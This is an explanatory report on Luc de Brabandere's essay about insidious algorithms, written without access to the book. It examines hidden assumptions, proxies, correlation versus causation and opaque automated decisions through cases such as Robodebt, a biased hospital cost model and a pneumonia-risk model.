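# Luc de Brabandere's "Petite philosophie des algorithmes sournois": its arguments, examples and reception

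## The author, the book and its structure

*Petite philosophie des algorithmes sournois* ("A little philosophy of sly algorithms") is an essay in French by Luc de Brabandere, a Belgian engineer in applied mathematics who became a business philosopher. It was reportedly published in 2019 by the French publisher Eyrolles. It reportedly makes four main claims: algorithms rest on unstated assumptions; numbers distort judgment; people who read data mistake correlation (two quantities vary together) for causation (changing one thing changes another); and automated decisions that nobody can inspect carry ethical and political risks.

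This report was prepared without access to any part of the book. Searches of the web and the press found no extract, table of contents, publisher's description or review, and the catalogues of the French and Belgian national libraries (the BnF and the KBR) were inaccessible. The four claims are therefore attributed to de Brabandere without a passage of his to support the attribution, and the evidence for and against them comes from other authors. The examples are not his either, except where a named source attributes them to him.

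### From applied mathematics to philosophy

De Brabandere's career is much better documented than his essay. He graduated from the Catholic University of Louvain in 1971 as a civil engineer in applied mathematics, a Belgian university title that need not involve construction. According to his page on Coursera, an online-course platform, he worked as a computer scientist and information services manager at the Générale de Banque, a large Belgian bank, until 1989. He was general manager of the Brussels Stock Exchange in 1990 and 1991, and chaired the National Geographic Institute, Belgium's mapping agency, in 1997 and 1998. In 2001 he joined Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an American strategy consultancy, where he became a partner and later a fellow of its research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute.

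De Brabandere received his philosophy degree in 2003, thirty-two years after his first degree, when he was already advising companies for a living. Sources disagree about what kind of degree it was. *Luc de Brabandere*, a profile from the Swiss business school IMD, credits him with a PhD, and Debongnie (2019), in a review of *Petite philosophie de la transformation digitale*, calls him a doctor of philosophy. CEDEP, an executive-education centre where he teaches, and Coursera both give the year but state only that he graduated. Professional biographies rarely omit a doctorate, so it is safer to say only that he graduated in philosophy.

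He has also taught at ETH Zurich, the Solvay Business School in Brussels, the École Centrale in Paris and the Louvain School of Management. He co-founded Cartoonbase, a communications agency where artists work alongside consultants. According to Debongnie, it began as a database of cartoons, and de Brabandere and others turned it into a company that makes short videos for businesses and institutions.

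De Brabandere trained in applied mathematics and ran a bank's information services, so he brings technical knowledge to a book about algorithms. But his documented hands-on work with computers ended in 1989, when bank software consisted largely of rules that programmers had written line by line. Most of today's disputes about algorithms concern systems that get their rules in another way. Nothing in his published biographies indicates that he has built such a system, so his authority on them is that of a philosopher and populariser.

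### Rigour without numbers

"Business philosopher" is not a regulated profession, and the label varies. IMD uses "corporate philosopher", while Debongnie writes *philosophe d'entreprise*. Penguin Random House's author note, *Luc De Brabandere*, describes his strategic seminars with boards and senior executives who want new products, a new direction for the company or long-term scenarios. A scenario is a coherent story about one possible future. Managers prepare several and ask how the company would fare in each, rather than trying to predict which one will come true.

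A philosopher contributes to such a meeting by working on the concepts the managers are using. Debongnie reports one of de Brabandere's examples, the Michelin guide, which started in the early days of the motor car as a list of places that repaired Michelin tyres and became a guide to restaurants. A better count of repair shops would have improved the original list, but turning it into a restaurant guide required somebody to see it as a different kind of thing. De Brabandere calls this sort of sideways move a "zigzag", a term IMD explains more broadly as movement between logic, creativity and critical judgment.

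The same idea runs through *Thinking in New Boxes*, which he wrote with Alan Iny. His literary agency, Aevitas Creative Management, lists it among his books on its page *Luc de Brabandère*. The book's title plays on the advice to "think outside the box". A box here is a simplified picture of the world, such as the picture of a tyre company as a firm that sells rubber. Nobody can think without such a picture, so the practical advice is to build another one and see what it reveals.

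CEDEP sums up de Brabandere's whole body of work, more than twenty books by its count, as a single project of "intellectual rigour when there are no numbers". To take an invented example, a newspaper's board might debate whether the paper still counts as a newspaper once most of its income comes from events. No dataset can settle the question, but logic can still expose errors in a director's argument, such as using "reader" in two senses or drawing a conclusion that does not follow from the premises.

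The project matters for algorithms because every calculation is preceded by reasoning that is not itself a calculation. Before a computer can rank job applicants, somebody has to decide what a good employee is and which facts about a person will indicate one. If that reasoning is poor, the result can be wrong even when the arithmetic is flawless. This account of how the essay fits with the rest of his work is a reconstruction, though a fairly safe one.

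His earlier books for managers give a further hint of his approach. *La valeur des idées* merges and reworks three of his earlier titles on creativity. According to Dunod, the publisher, each of its eleven chapters is titled with a pair of words that only seem to contradict each other, and the stated principle is to distinguish in order to unite. A companion volume, *Le plaisir des idées*, deals with cognitive biases, the systematic errors that come from quick and unconscious rules of thought. Dunod's notice presents these rules as shortcuts that people cannot do without and that sometimes turn into short circuits. It also traces every big failure it lists to a bias, including a huge loss at the bank Société Générale and a commercial flop at Coca-Cola. That claim is too strong. If the Société Générale loss is the one from 2008, calling it a bias explains little, because a trader's concealed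 positions and weak internal controls had a great deal to do with it.

Still, the idea of a shortcut is useful here, because a manager's rule of thumb and a rule in a computer program both save effort by ignoring most of the facts. Both work well in the conditions they were made for and can fail outside them. De Brabandere returned to computers in *Be Logical, Be Creative, Be Critical*, published in December 2021. The bookseller's notice, SIDE's *Be Logical*, places them in a long line of tools. Early inventions added to human strength or made the invisible visible, and computers similarly extend thought. On this view, a computer helps a person think, so it is reasonable to ask what that person has stopped checking.

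### The book, its date and its title

Few bibliographic details of the essay on algorithms are available. Éditions Eyrolles' *Auteur Luc De Brabandere* confirms that he is one of the firm's authors, but no record gives a subtitle, page count, collection, co-author or illustrator, or confirms the 2019 date. Writing in October 2019, Debongnie calls another book de Brabandere's latest and his nineteenth, a kind of count reviewers tend to take from the jacket, and does not mention the Eyrolles title. This is consistent with the essay appearing earlier that year, in the last weeks of 2019 or later, so the year is best treated as reported.

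De Brabandere also wrote *Petite philosophie de la transformation digitale*, which is easy to confuse with this book. Its subtitle refers to the art of the zigzag, and it is a 132-page volume from Manitoba, whereas Eyrolles published this one. It opens with a chapter on how the world as a whole is becoming digital, moves to the relation between people and machines, and closes with creativity. The two titles begin with the same two words, the subjects are closely related, and the books may have been published in the same year. A careless reader could easily attribute an argument to the wrong book, but the contents of the Manitoba book are not evidence of what the Eyrolles book contains.

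For the same reason, this report cannot give the book's chapter order. The four claims run from assumptions through numbers and causes to decisions because a person first chooses what to measure, then sees a pattern in the measurements, then acts on it. De Brabandere may have arranged his material differently.

The French adjective *sournois* in the title means sly or underhand when applied to a person. It describes somebody who hides what they are doing, usually at another's expense. French speakers also apply it to things that do damage before anyone notices, such as an illness. In that sense, the natural English translation is "insidious".

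Calling an algorithm sly and calling it insidious are different accusations. Slyness requires an intention, which an algorithm doesn't have, so the word in this sense can only apply to the people behind it, such as the owners of a shopping site who quietly rank their own products first. An algorithm can be insidious even if everyone involved acted in good faith, for example when it has contained a mistaken assumption for years. The claims about assumptions, numbers and correlation need only this weaker sense. The claim about opaque decisions can involve either, since some systems are hard to understand because they are complicated and others because a company keeps them secret.

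The distinction between slyness and insidiousness affects the remedy. Honest designers can also build insidious procedures, so fixing them has to include looking for unintended faults. If the trouble were mainly slyness, the remedy would be to catch and punish the people responsible.

### Algorithms and learned models

An algorithm is a finite series of exact instructions that leads from given data to a result. Lecocq (2025), in *Le pouvoir du code*, a talk on algorithms in nursing, gives much the same definition and adds that an algorithm becomes software once somebody expresses it in a computer language and a computer carries it out. So an algorithm is a method that can exist without a machine.

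Splitting a restaurant bill is an everyday case:

1. Add up the prices of everything the table ordered.
2. Add ten per cent for the tip.
3. Divide the total by the number of people.

If four friends order food for 80 euros, the second step brings the bill to 88 euros and the third divides it into shares of 22 euros. The series is finite because it stops after the third step. It is exact because anyone who follows it with the same bill gets the same answer. "Leave a decent tip" would not be exact, since two people could follow it and pay different amounts.

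A person wrote this rule, and anyone at the table can read it. The friend who had only a salad can object that the third step treats unequal meals as equal. Much software still works like this. A bank might grant a loan only if the monthly payments are at most a third of the applicant's income. Rejected applicants can find out which condition they failed, and the bank can explain why it chose a third.

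A learned model is a program whose rule for turning data into results comes from fitting to past examples. No person writes the rule out. The same bank could go about its lending this way. Suppose it has records of eight past borrowers, with invented figures:

| Payments as a share of income | 12% | 18% | 24% | 29% | 32% | 35% | 41% | 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | repaid | repaid | repaid | defaulted | defaulted | repaid | defaulted | defaulted |

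The bank's programmers leave the limit blank, so the rule becomes "lend if the share is at most *t*". They then write a short procedure that tries one value of *t* after another and counts the mistakes each would have produced on the eight borrowers. A mistake is a loan to someone who defaulted or a refusal to someone who repaid. The old limit of a third produces three mistakes, because it approves the borrowers at 29 and 32 per cent, who defaulted, and rejects the one at 35 per cent, who repaid. Any limit between 24 and 29 per cent produces only one mistake, the refusal at 35 per cent, and every other limit produces more. The procedure therefore picks a value in that range, say 27 per cent, and the bank applies it to the next applicant.

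No one at the bank chose 27 per cent, and the only reason for it is that it fitted the records. Had the borrowers at 29 and 32 per cent repaid, the best limit would have been between 35 and 41 per cent, with no change to the code. To find out why an applicant at 30 per cent was turned down, one would have to look at the history of eight other people.

With one adjustable number, the resulting rule is still easy to read. Practical models have many more. A common design gives each fact about the applicant a weight, multiplies and adds,

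score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and grants the loan if the score is high enough. The *x*'s are the facts (income, age, years at the same address) and the *w*'s are the weights, which the fitting procedure nudges up or down, over and over, until the mistakes on past cases stop falling. With five weights, a patient person can still work out what drives a decision. The largest current models have billions of adjustable numbers in far more tangled arrangements. An engineer can print every one of them and still be unable to give a refused applicant a reason.

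Strictly speaking, a learned model is also an algorithm, since the computer follows exact instructions each time it computes a score. People still choose the past cases and the facts to record about each person, and they decide what counts as a mistake. The bank's procedure counts refusing a good customer and lending to a bad one as equal mistakes, although the first costs the bank some interest and the second may cost it the whole loan. The programmers made that choice, perhaps without noticing, when they wrote the line that counts mistakes.

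## Hidden assumptions and the limits of measurement

### Every algorithm has a starting point

The bank's programmers made a value judgment when they counted both kinds of lending mistake as equal. De Brabandere made the general point in a late 2022 podcast interview, Positive Leadership's *Clarifying your thinking (with Luc de Brabandere)*, where he argued that even the most powerful algorithm starts from a set of simplifications that only people can define. Earlier in the interview he defined a "box" in almost the same words, so in his vocabulary an algorithm is a box that somebody has turned into instructions.

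An essay on the history of computing contains a related thought. To program a computer, wrote de Brabandere in *Homo informaticus*, people must first take a piece of thinking apart, because nobody can encode a thought without having decoded it. Whoever does so has to decide which parts the machine will need. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every algorithm works on a simplified version of its subject.
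2. Whoever simplifies has to choose what to keep and what to drop.
3. People make those choices according to what they think matters.
4. So every algorithm contains somebody's view of what matters.

The American mathematician Cathy O'Neil reached much the same conclusion in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), where she described models as opinions embedded in mathematics.

This claim is too broad to hold for every algorithm. The schoolbook method for multiplying two numbers doesn't simplify anything or express anyone's opinion. Enssib's *Les algorithmes, les médias et la culture* similarly overgeneralizes when it states that an algorithm never processes information without ranking it, even though a few lines earlier it lists multiplication among the things algorithms do.

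Chess, one of de Brabandere's own examples, also fits his argument poorly, because the rules are the whole of the game and a program that contains them leaves nothing out. Older chess programs did include human simplifications, such as counting a queen as nine pawns. But AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. De Brabandere would point out that people still gave it the rules and the aim of winning. That matters little in chess, where everyone agrees on what winning is. But people disagree about what a good result would be in lending, welfare or medicine, so a programmer who writes one definition into the code takes a side in that disagreement.

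His other examples are of this contested kind. He told the podcast's host that fighting fake news with algorithms scares him, because somebody has to program the filter. He also asked listeners to imagine that women, or Ethiopians, had programmed all the world's algorithms, and said the world would be different.

The economist Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested something close to that second suggestion in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They had about 400 AI engineers build programs to predict people's mathematics scores, and randomly varied what each engineer received, including the quality of the data. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Programs by women and by minority engineers were no less biased than the others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them. The programmer's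 identity makes some difference, but less than de Brabandere's remark suggests.

The data also reflect choices. According to a review in La Vie des idées (2021) of a fieldwork study of programming, people assemble data with tools shaped by their makers' beliefs and constraints, and an algorithm results from a series of decisions that others could dispute. This supports the argument's second step. It also means that the programmer is often only the last of several people to make a choice.

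### Robodebt

None of this shows that the assumptions are hidden or harmful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which is not de Brabandere's example, is a good case for examining both possibilities.

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, calculates many of them from what a person earned each fortnight. In 2016 the government automated the comparison of these earnings with the tax office's annual figures. If the tax figure was higher than the earnings a person had declared, the system sent the person a request to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If the person gave no satisfactory answer, the system spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. *Résister à l'algocratie* (Magos, 2020), a Belgian booklet for people who work with families, describes threatening emails and automated calls, and debts that people found hard or impossible to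 contest.

An invented case shows the fault. Suppose the full benefit is 500 a fortnight and falls by half of any earnings above 200:

benefit = 500 − ½ × (earnings − 200), but never more than 500 or less than 0.

A woman earns 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and correctly receives 500 in each. Her income for the year is 26,000, which averages 1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. On earnings of 1,000 the benefit would be 500 − ½ × 800 = 100. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid 400 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her 5,200, although she owes nothing.

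Averaging can also go wrong for people who were on benefit all year, and not always in the same direction:

| Invented case | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit after averaging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for 13 fortnights at 2,000, then 13 on benefit with no earnings | 6,500 | 1,300 | False debt of 5,200 |
| On benefit all year, earns 2,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest | 6,500 | 2,600 | False debt of 3,900 |
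| On benefit all year, earns 400 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest | 11,700 | 13,000 | 1,300 too generous |
| On benefit all year, earns 1,000 every fortnight | 2,600 | 2,600 | Correct |

The method is reliable for people with steady earnings. Many people on benefits have just lost a job, just found one or rely on casual work, so the assumption of steady earnings was weakest for the group to which the government applied it.

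The government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, when it abandoned the practice days before the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful. Magos is wrong to write that a Senate inquiry forced the government to suspend the system in May 2017. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful demands against some 433,000 people at more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

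Robodebt supports the claim about hidden assumptions, with two amendments. In the third step of the argument, designers choose according to what they think matters. But "earnings are spread evenly over the year" is a statement of fact rather than a value or an opinion. It is false for a great many people, and it was attractive because the annual figures were already available and cost almost nothing to use. The value judgment was the decision that people who could not produce old payslips should bear the financial cost of the uncertainty. O'Neil's word "opinion" suits that decision much better than it suits dividing annual earnings by 26.

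The assumption was also hidden from some people but not others. The Royal Commission found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the people who received the letters did not have this advice. The averaging rule might at first have passed for an honest mistake, insidious in the sense of the book's title, but "sly" became a fair word for officials' conduct once they carried on after being warned.

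### What a number leaves out

De Brabandere is much less explicit about numbers. On the podcast he divided a company into an area with numbers, where rigour comes fairly easily because nobody misunderstands "37", and an area without them, which includes ethics, creativity and the company's image. Here he comes closer to praising numbers than to warning about them.

He goes a little further in *The art of thinking in a digital world* (Haanaes and de Brabandere, 2026), an article about a later book of his. He and Haanaes note that a market segmentation is not the market and that accounting is not finance, and say the danger lies in forgetting the difference. They also describe a doctor advising a cyclist. They argue that "Don't ride too fast" and "don't exceed 145 heartbeats per minute" are both useless advice, while "Ride only as fast as you can still hold a conversation" is rigorous and needs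 no number.

The example is good, though it does not quite prove what they want. A cyclist with a heart-rate monitor can follow the 145 rule exactly, but 145 beats per minute may be gentle exercise for a person of 25 and close to the limit for one of 70. The ability to talk is a better guide because it depends on how breathless the particular rider is. But it is still a proxy, as heart rate is: an easily measured or observed quantity that takes the place of the one the doctor cares about, the strain on the heart.

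In neither place does de Brabandere say that numbers distort judgment, the claim that his book on algorithms reportedly makes. A version that fits what he does say would be:

1. A calculation can use only what somebody has measured and entered.
2. Much of what matters is hard to measure.
3. Designers therefore often enter a proxy.
4. In some cases the proxy and the real goal diverge.
5. In those cases, people who act on the result serve the proxy at the expense of the goal.

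This can happen in newsrooms without any automated decision. Bastin (2021), in *Le public et ses algorithmes*, reviews Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work*, for which Christin observed one French and one American news site. Software that counts visits influenced what journalists did at both sites, but the French editors seemed more sensitive to clicks than the Americans. Since the two newsrooms responded differently to such counts, a proxy's influence must depend partly on the people who read it.

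### Cost in place of need

The best-known measurement of a proxy's effects is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published in *Science* in October 2019. De Brabandere's book reportedly appeared the same year, but nothing connects the two. The researchers studied a commercial learned model that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and easier appointments. The purpose was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year.

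Cost understates the needs of patients who receive less care, although it seems a sensible choice at first because sick people cost more than healthy ones and insurers record every payment. Patients generate costs only when they are treated, and Black patients in the United States on average receive less treatment for the same illnesses. In an invented example, cost equals need multiplied by access to care, and access is 1 for one patient and 0.8 for another. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of 9 or more, the first patient qualifies with a need of 9, while the second must have a need of 9 ÷ 0.8 = 11.25, which is 25 per cent higher, to get the same help.

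Obermeyer and colleagues had the records and model scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared the scores with the patients' actual health, using diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients had also cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

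The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The error was in choosing to predict costs, so an engineer who checked only the model's accuracy would have found little wrong.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the pattern in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. When they changed the target to a combination of predicted cost and predicted health, the bias fell by 84 per cent. Within days of publication, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the model's owner, and told it to stop using the product unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a 2021 guide for health organisations, Obermeyer and others reported that they had since found the same kind of mistake in many other tools. A 2024 federal rule prohibited hospitals and insurers that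 take federal money from discriminating through such tools, and required them to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk.

### Would a person do better?

One could reply that clerks and doctors also work from assumptions they never state. De Brabandere would agree, since he and Haanaes describe cognitive bias as a trade-off people make for speed. If every mental picture is a simplification, a caseworker's picture of a typical benefit claimant, which nobody else can inspect, is one too.

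The evidence suggests that people do somewhat better than bad software and worse than good software. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed the fraud findings it had made between 2013 and 2015. Software alone made about 40,000 of them, and 85 per cent were wrong. Staff played some part in about 22,600 others, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The cases may have differed in other ways, but 44 per cent is still a high error rate for accusations of fraud. In the hospital study, doctors made the final decision on patients with middling scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, far less than a model with a better target would have.

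Software mainly changes how many people a mistaken assumption affects. Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could contact an employer when the dates were unclear. Under the scheme, the agency was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. A mistaken line of code applies to everyone at once, while a clerk with a mistaken idea about casual work harms only the people whose files that clerk handles, and a colleague may see it differently.

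A second reply is that a written rule can at least be read and repaired. The hospital model bears this out, since a change of target removed most of the bias in a way that no training course for doctors could match. (The researchers did not even need to read the model. They needed its scores and the patients' health records, and few outsiders ever get both.)

Robodebt shows that a readable rule may help little if nobody has the power to insist that its flaws be corrected. Simple arithmetic was enough to find the flaw in dividing annual income by 26. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme for two more years.

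The claim about hidden assumptions therefore holds in a narrower form. Algorithms that judge people rest on assumptions that somebody chose or left unexamined, and one bad assumption can affect hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops it. This does not mean that a human decision would have been fairer. The claim that numbers distort judgment needs more qualification. In the hospital case, one particular number caused the damage, and replacing it with a better one removed most of it. Obermeyer and colleagues also needed numbers to discover that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score, which no doctor or patient could have seen from a single case.

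## Correlation, causation and unexplained decisions

### The sneeze and the explosion

Machine-learning models work from patterns in past records, but a pattern does not show what caused it. De Brabandere's book reportedly warns against mistaking correlation for causation.

De Brabandere's *A Very Short History of Critical Thinking*, a 2026 magazine article, is the documented text that comes closest to that warning. In it he describes the fallacy of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after that, so because of that". In one example, somebody sneezes just before a gas explosion and believes for a second or two that the sneeze set it off. He says some people call this the "achoo effect". His other example is that he joined BCG in 2001 and its revenue has since quadrupled.

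Neither example involves an algorithm, and strictly speaking neither is a correlation, because a correlation requires many cases and each example is just one event following another. The classic example of correlation without causation is storks and births. In 2000 the British scientist Robert Matthews compared 17 European countries and found that those with more storks also had more births. Large countries have room for more of both. Country size is a confounder, a third factor that influences both and so makes them correlate. Lambrecht and Tucker, in *On Storks and Babies*, point out that the patterns marketers find in their data are rarely so obviously absurd. Because a plausible story makes a correlation look like a cause, they recommend field experiments.

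De Brabandere puts *post hoc* among the formal fallacies, those with a faulty logical structure. Most logic textbooks classify it as informal, which suits algorithms better. Only facts about the market can show whether "Sales rose after the campaign, so the campaign raised them" is right. Similarly, a programmer who checks every line of a program will find no fault in a rule that rests on a coincidence.

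De Brabandere discusses causes in more depth in *Petite philosophie de la transformation digitale*. According to Debongnie, that book covers Aristotle, Hume, Kant and Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, and credits Wiener with adding a fifth cause, feedback, to Aristotle's four. Feedback occurs when a result affects whatever produced it, as when a warm room makes a thermostat switch off the heating. It matters a good deal for predictions, because people act on them and can change the outcome.

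### "Correlation is enough"

*Be Logical, Be Creative, Be Critical*, which de Brabandere wrote with Lina Benmehrez, starts from a dispute about whether science still needs causes. The notice at Decitre, a French bookseller, traces the book to the summer of 2008, when *The Atlantic* asked on its cover whether Google was making people stupid and *Wired* announced the end of science. The article behind the *Wired* cover was "The End of Theory", by its editor-in-chief, Chris Anderson. On a book-recommendation site, de Brabandere instead traces the book to John Brockman's collection of 150 short essays on how the internet changes thinking.

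Scientists learn early that a correlation proves little without a model of the mechanism behind it. Anderson thought this rule belonged to a time when data were scarce. His example was Google, which ranked web pages largely by the links between them, with no theory of what made one page better than another, and translated between languages without knowing their grammar. He wrote that "correlation is enough" and that, given enough data, scientists could do without hypotheses and let statistical programs look for patterns.

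Anderson's examples were well chosen. Translation programs improved enormously once they learned from texts instead of linguists' rules, and much of AI has since adopted the same approach. But ranking and translation depend on which things usually occur together. The main reply to Anderson is that a company often cannot predict from records alone what will happen if it changes something.

*Les limites des modèles comportementaux du big data*, a column on the website of the economist Paul Seabright, gives the example of eBay, which calculated a return of 1,400 per cent on its online advertising from the correlation between its spending and customers' purchases. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested this by switching off search advertisements in some American regions and keeping them running in others. They found that the true return was minus 63 per cent, or 37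 dollars back for every 100 spent, because most of the people who clicked on the advertisements would have bought from eBay anyway.

Stricter statistics can reduce the number of coincidences found in a large dataset. Among 1,000 unrelated quantities there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. If an analyst accepts any correlation that would arise by chance only once in 1,000 times, about 500 pairs will pass. A stricter threshold removes most of them. It does not remove a correlation produced by a confounder, such as the one between storks and births. That correlation is real, and more observations would only make it more certain.

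French critics also criticised Anderson's idea of data. Noyer and Carmes (2013), in *L'irrésistible montée de l'algorithmique*, call his article a provocative fable and a symptom of the merger of capitalism and computing. More usefully, they take up the sociologist Bruno Latour's suggestion that data should be called *obtenues*, "things obtained", instead of *données*, literally "things given", because somebody always had to produce them. The lawyer Basdevant also attributes the claim that theory is over to *The Fourth Paradigm*, a 2009 collection by Microsoft researchers. This is unfair, since the collection presented data-intensive science as an addition to experiment, theory and simulation. The argument has lasted, and Ganascia (2022), in *Enjeux épistémologiques de la science des données*, still divides the field between people who say that correlations are now sufficient and those who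 disagree.

*What Will Happen if you Mix Big Data With Creativity*, 4P square's undated account of a talk by De Brabandere, may contain his own answer. He argued that big data can discover what is hidden but can never invent. It could have suggested to Kepler that planets move in ellipses, but it could not have given Darwin the idea of natural selection. "Never" is too strong, since nothing in principle prevents a program from proposing a mechanism and testing it. The contrast is still a good one, because the ellipse describes where a planet will be but not why, while natural selection explains how species change.

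### The asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s medical project that shows what can happen when a hospital has a pattern but no explanation for it. De Brabandere is not known to have used this example.

American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They trained several kinds of model on data from past patients. The most accurate was a neural network, which had so many interacting weights that nobody could understand how it made its predictions. Another method produced plain if-then rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

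Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Their explanation was that hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 asthma patients die with that care, that 200 would die without it, and that 100 of 1,000 other patients die. The records then contain

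P(death | asthma) = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%
P(death | no asthma) = 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.

A model that fits these records correctly puts asthma patients at half the risk of the others. If a hospital uses it to decide whom to send home, they are among the first to go. But the figure of 5 per cent describes patients who were in intensive care. The figure the hospital needs is

P(death | asthma, *do*(send home)) = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%.

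The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation to distinguish what happens when someone intervenes from what the records contain. For every 1,000 asthma patients sent home, 150 more would die. The model's arithmetic would have been correct, and it would have tested as accurate on more records from the same hospitals.

Caruana had trained the neural network himself on the same patients, and it had probably picked up the same pattern. The team could have corrected for asthma, but the network might have contained similar mistakes that nobody had thought to look for. They decided not to use it on patients, so it caused no deaths.

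The 2015 paper offered a better way out. Caruana and colleagues built a model that gives each fact about a patient its own contribution to the risk, plus a limited number of contributions from pairs of facts, and draws each one as a graph. In the simplest version, the contribution of asthma is the logarithm of a ratio of odds. With the invented numbers, the odds of dying are 50 to 950 for asthma patients and 100 to 900 for the others, which gives

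ln[(50 ÷ 950) ÷ (100 ÷ 900)] ≈ −0.75.

A doctor can easily spot a minus sign next to "asthma". With 200 deaths the contribution would be about +0.81, but nobody can get that number from the records, because almost all asthma patients received the extra care. Somebody with medical knowledge has to correct the graph by hand. Deleting asthma from the data beforehand would work less well, because the model could learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

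On the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients, the readable model found the asthma pattern again. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for the same reason. It predicted deaths at least as well as the less readable methods the team compared it with. The computer scientist Denis describes deep neural networks as gaining predictive power but becoming opaque. In this case the less readable methods offered no such gain, but the patients' records were neat tables of a few dozen facts. Readable models do much worse on photographs or free text.

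### When a forecast is enough

Anderson's defenders can answer that many decisions require only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, two of whom later worked on the hospital-cost study, made this case in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) with two decisions about the weather. A farmer deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a good forecast.

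In a reply to Anderson, BCG, de Brabandere's own firm, advises managers to ask how confident they are that a correlation will recur, and what they would lose if they acted on it and were wrong. Sensors in New York City's sewers measure grease. An unexpected concentration may point to an unlicensed restaurant or to something else, but sending an inspector costs little. An Australian supermarket and a car insurer combined their data and found that people who buy red meat and milk are good insurance risks, while people who buy pasta and spirits and refuel at night are poor ones. BCG considers it reasonable to aim advertising at the meat and milk buyers, but riskier to base premiums on what people buy, because customers might find out.

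This is sensible advice, but it would not have protected the asthma patients. BCG treats knowledge of causes mainly as a way to be surer that a correlation will continue. The link between asthma and survival was reliable and would have continued unless hospitals acted on it, because doing so would have ended the treatment that produced it.

Causes matter when a decision alters the outcome, as a hospital's decision affects whether a patient lives but carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. Wiener's concept of feedback describes this effect of decisions on outcomes. Dupuy's *Science without Philosophy* (2018) discusses an extreme version, in which a prediction prevents the future it predicts, as in the film *Minority Report*, where the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed.

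Feedback can also hide a mistake. Applicants rejected under the bank's learned limit of 27 per cent never get the chance to repay, so the bank never records the cases that would show the limit was too strict. The umbrella argument is right about many decisions, but not about most decisions in lending and medical care.

### What the person judged loses

If the Australian insurer did charge pasta buyers more and one of them asked why, it could truthfully reply that people who buy pasta make more claims. This would explain how the insurer set her premium but would include nothing about her driving, because nobody knows why pasta and accidents go together. She could not contest the explanation, since she did buy the pasta. An insurer whose system has learned only correlations may have no better reason to give, and if the system combines thousands of them, the insurer may be unable to give even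 a reason like this.

None of de Brabandere's documented texts discusses automated decisions about individuals at length, but his account of critical thinking suggests what he would object to. He traces "critical" to the Greek *kriterion*, the rule used to judge, and advises people to trust cautiously and be wary of the source, the strength of the argument, the medium and their own ability to judge. Someone who receives an unexplained refusal can't see the rule and has no argument to examine. On the politics, he recommends Douglas Rushkoff's *Program or Be Programmed* and quotes its question of whether people direct technology or let themselves be directed by it and by "those who have mastered it".

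In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people may be unable to find out how a system reached a result: secrecy, technical difficulty and complexity.

Secrecy means that a company or an agency could explain the result but chooses not to. In *L'emprise des algorithmes*, Desmoulin-Canselier (2018) reviews *The Black Box Society*, the American lawyer Frank Pasquale's book on the subject, and writes that internet and finance companies use algorithms in ways that are opaque and infringe people's liberties, sometimes directly. Secrecy mainly stops people from contesting a decision, because someone who cannot see the file cannot point out that it contains another person's debts.

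A technically difficult rule may be public and still useless to most of the people it governs. In 2016 the French education ministry gave a pupils' association the code that allocated university places, printed on about twenty pages. A programmer could work through it, but few parents or members of parliament could, and they cannot debate a rule they do not understand. The main loss is public control. In *Waarom de computer beter niet beslist*, the Belgian researchers Mazijn and Ginis suspect that opacity sometimes suits organisations. They argue that organisations introduce many algorithms to avoid very complicated discussions, and that opacity must not become an excuse to ignore hard social questions.

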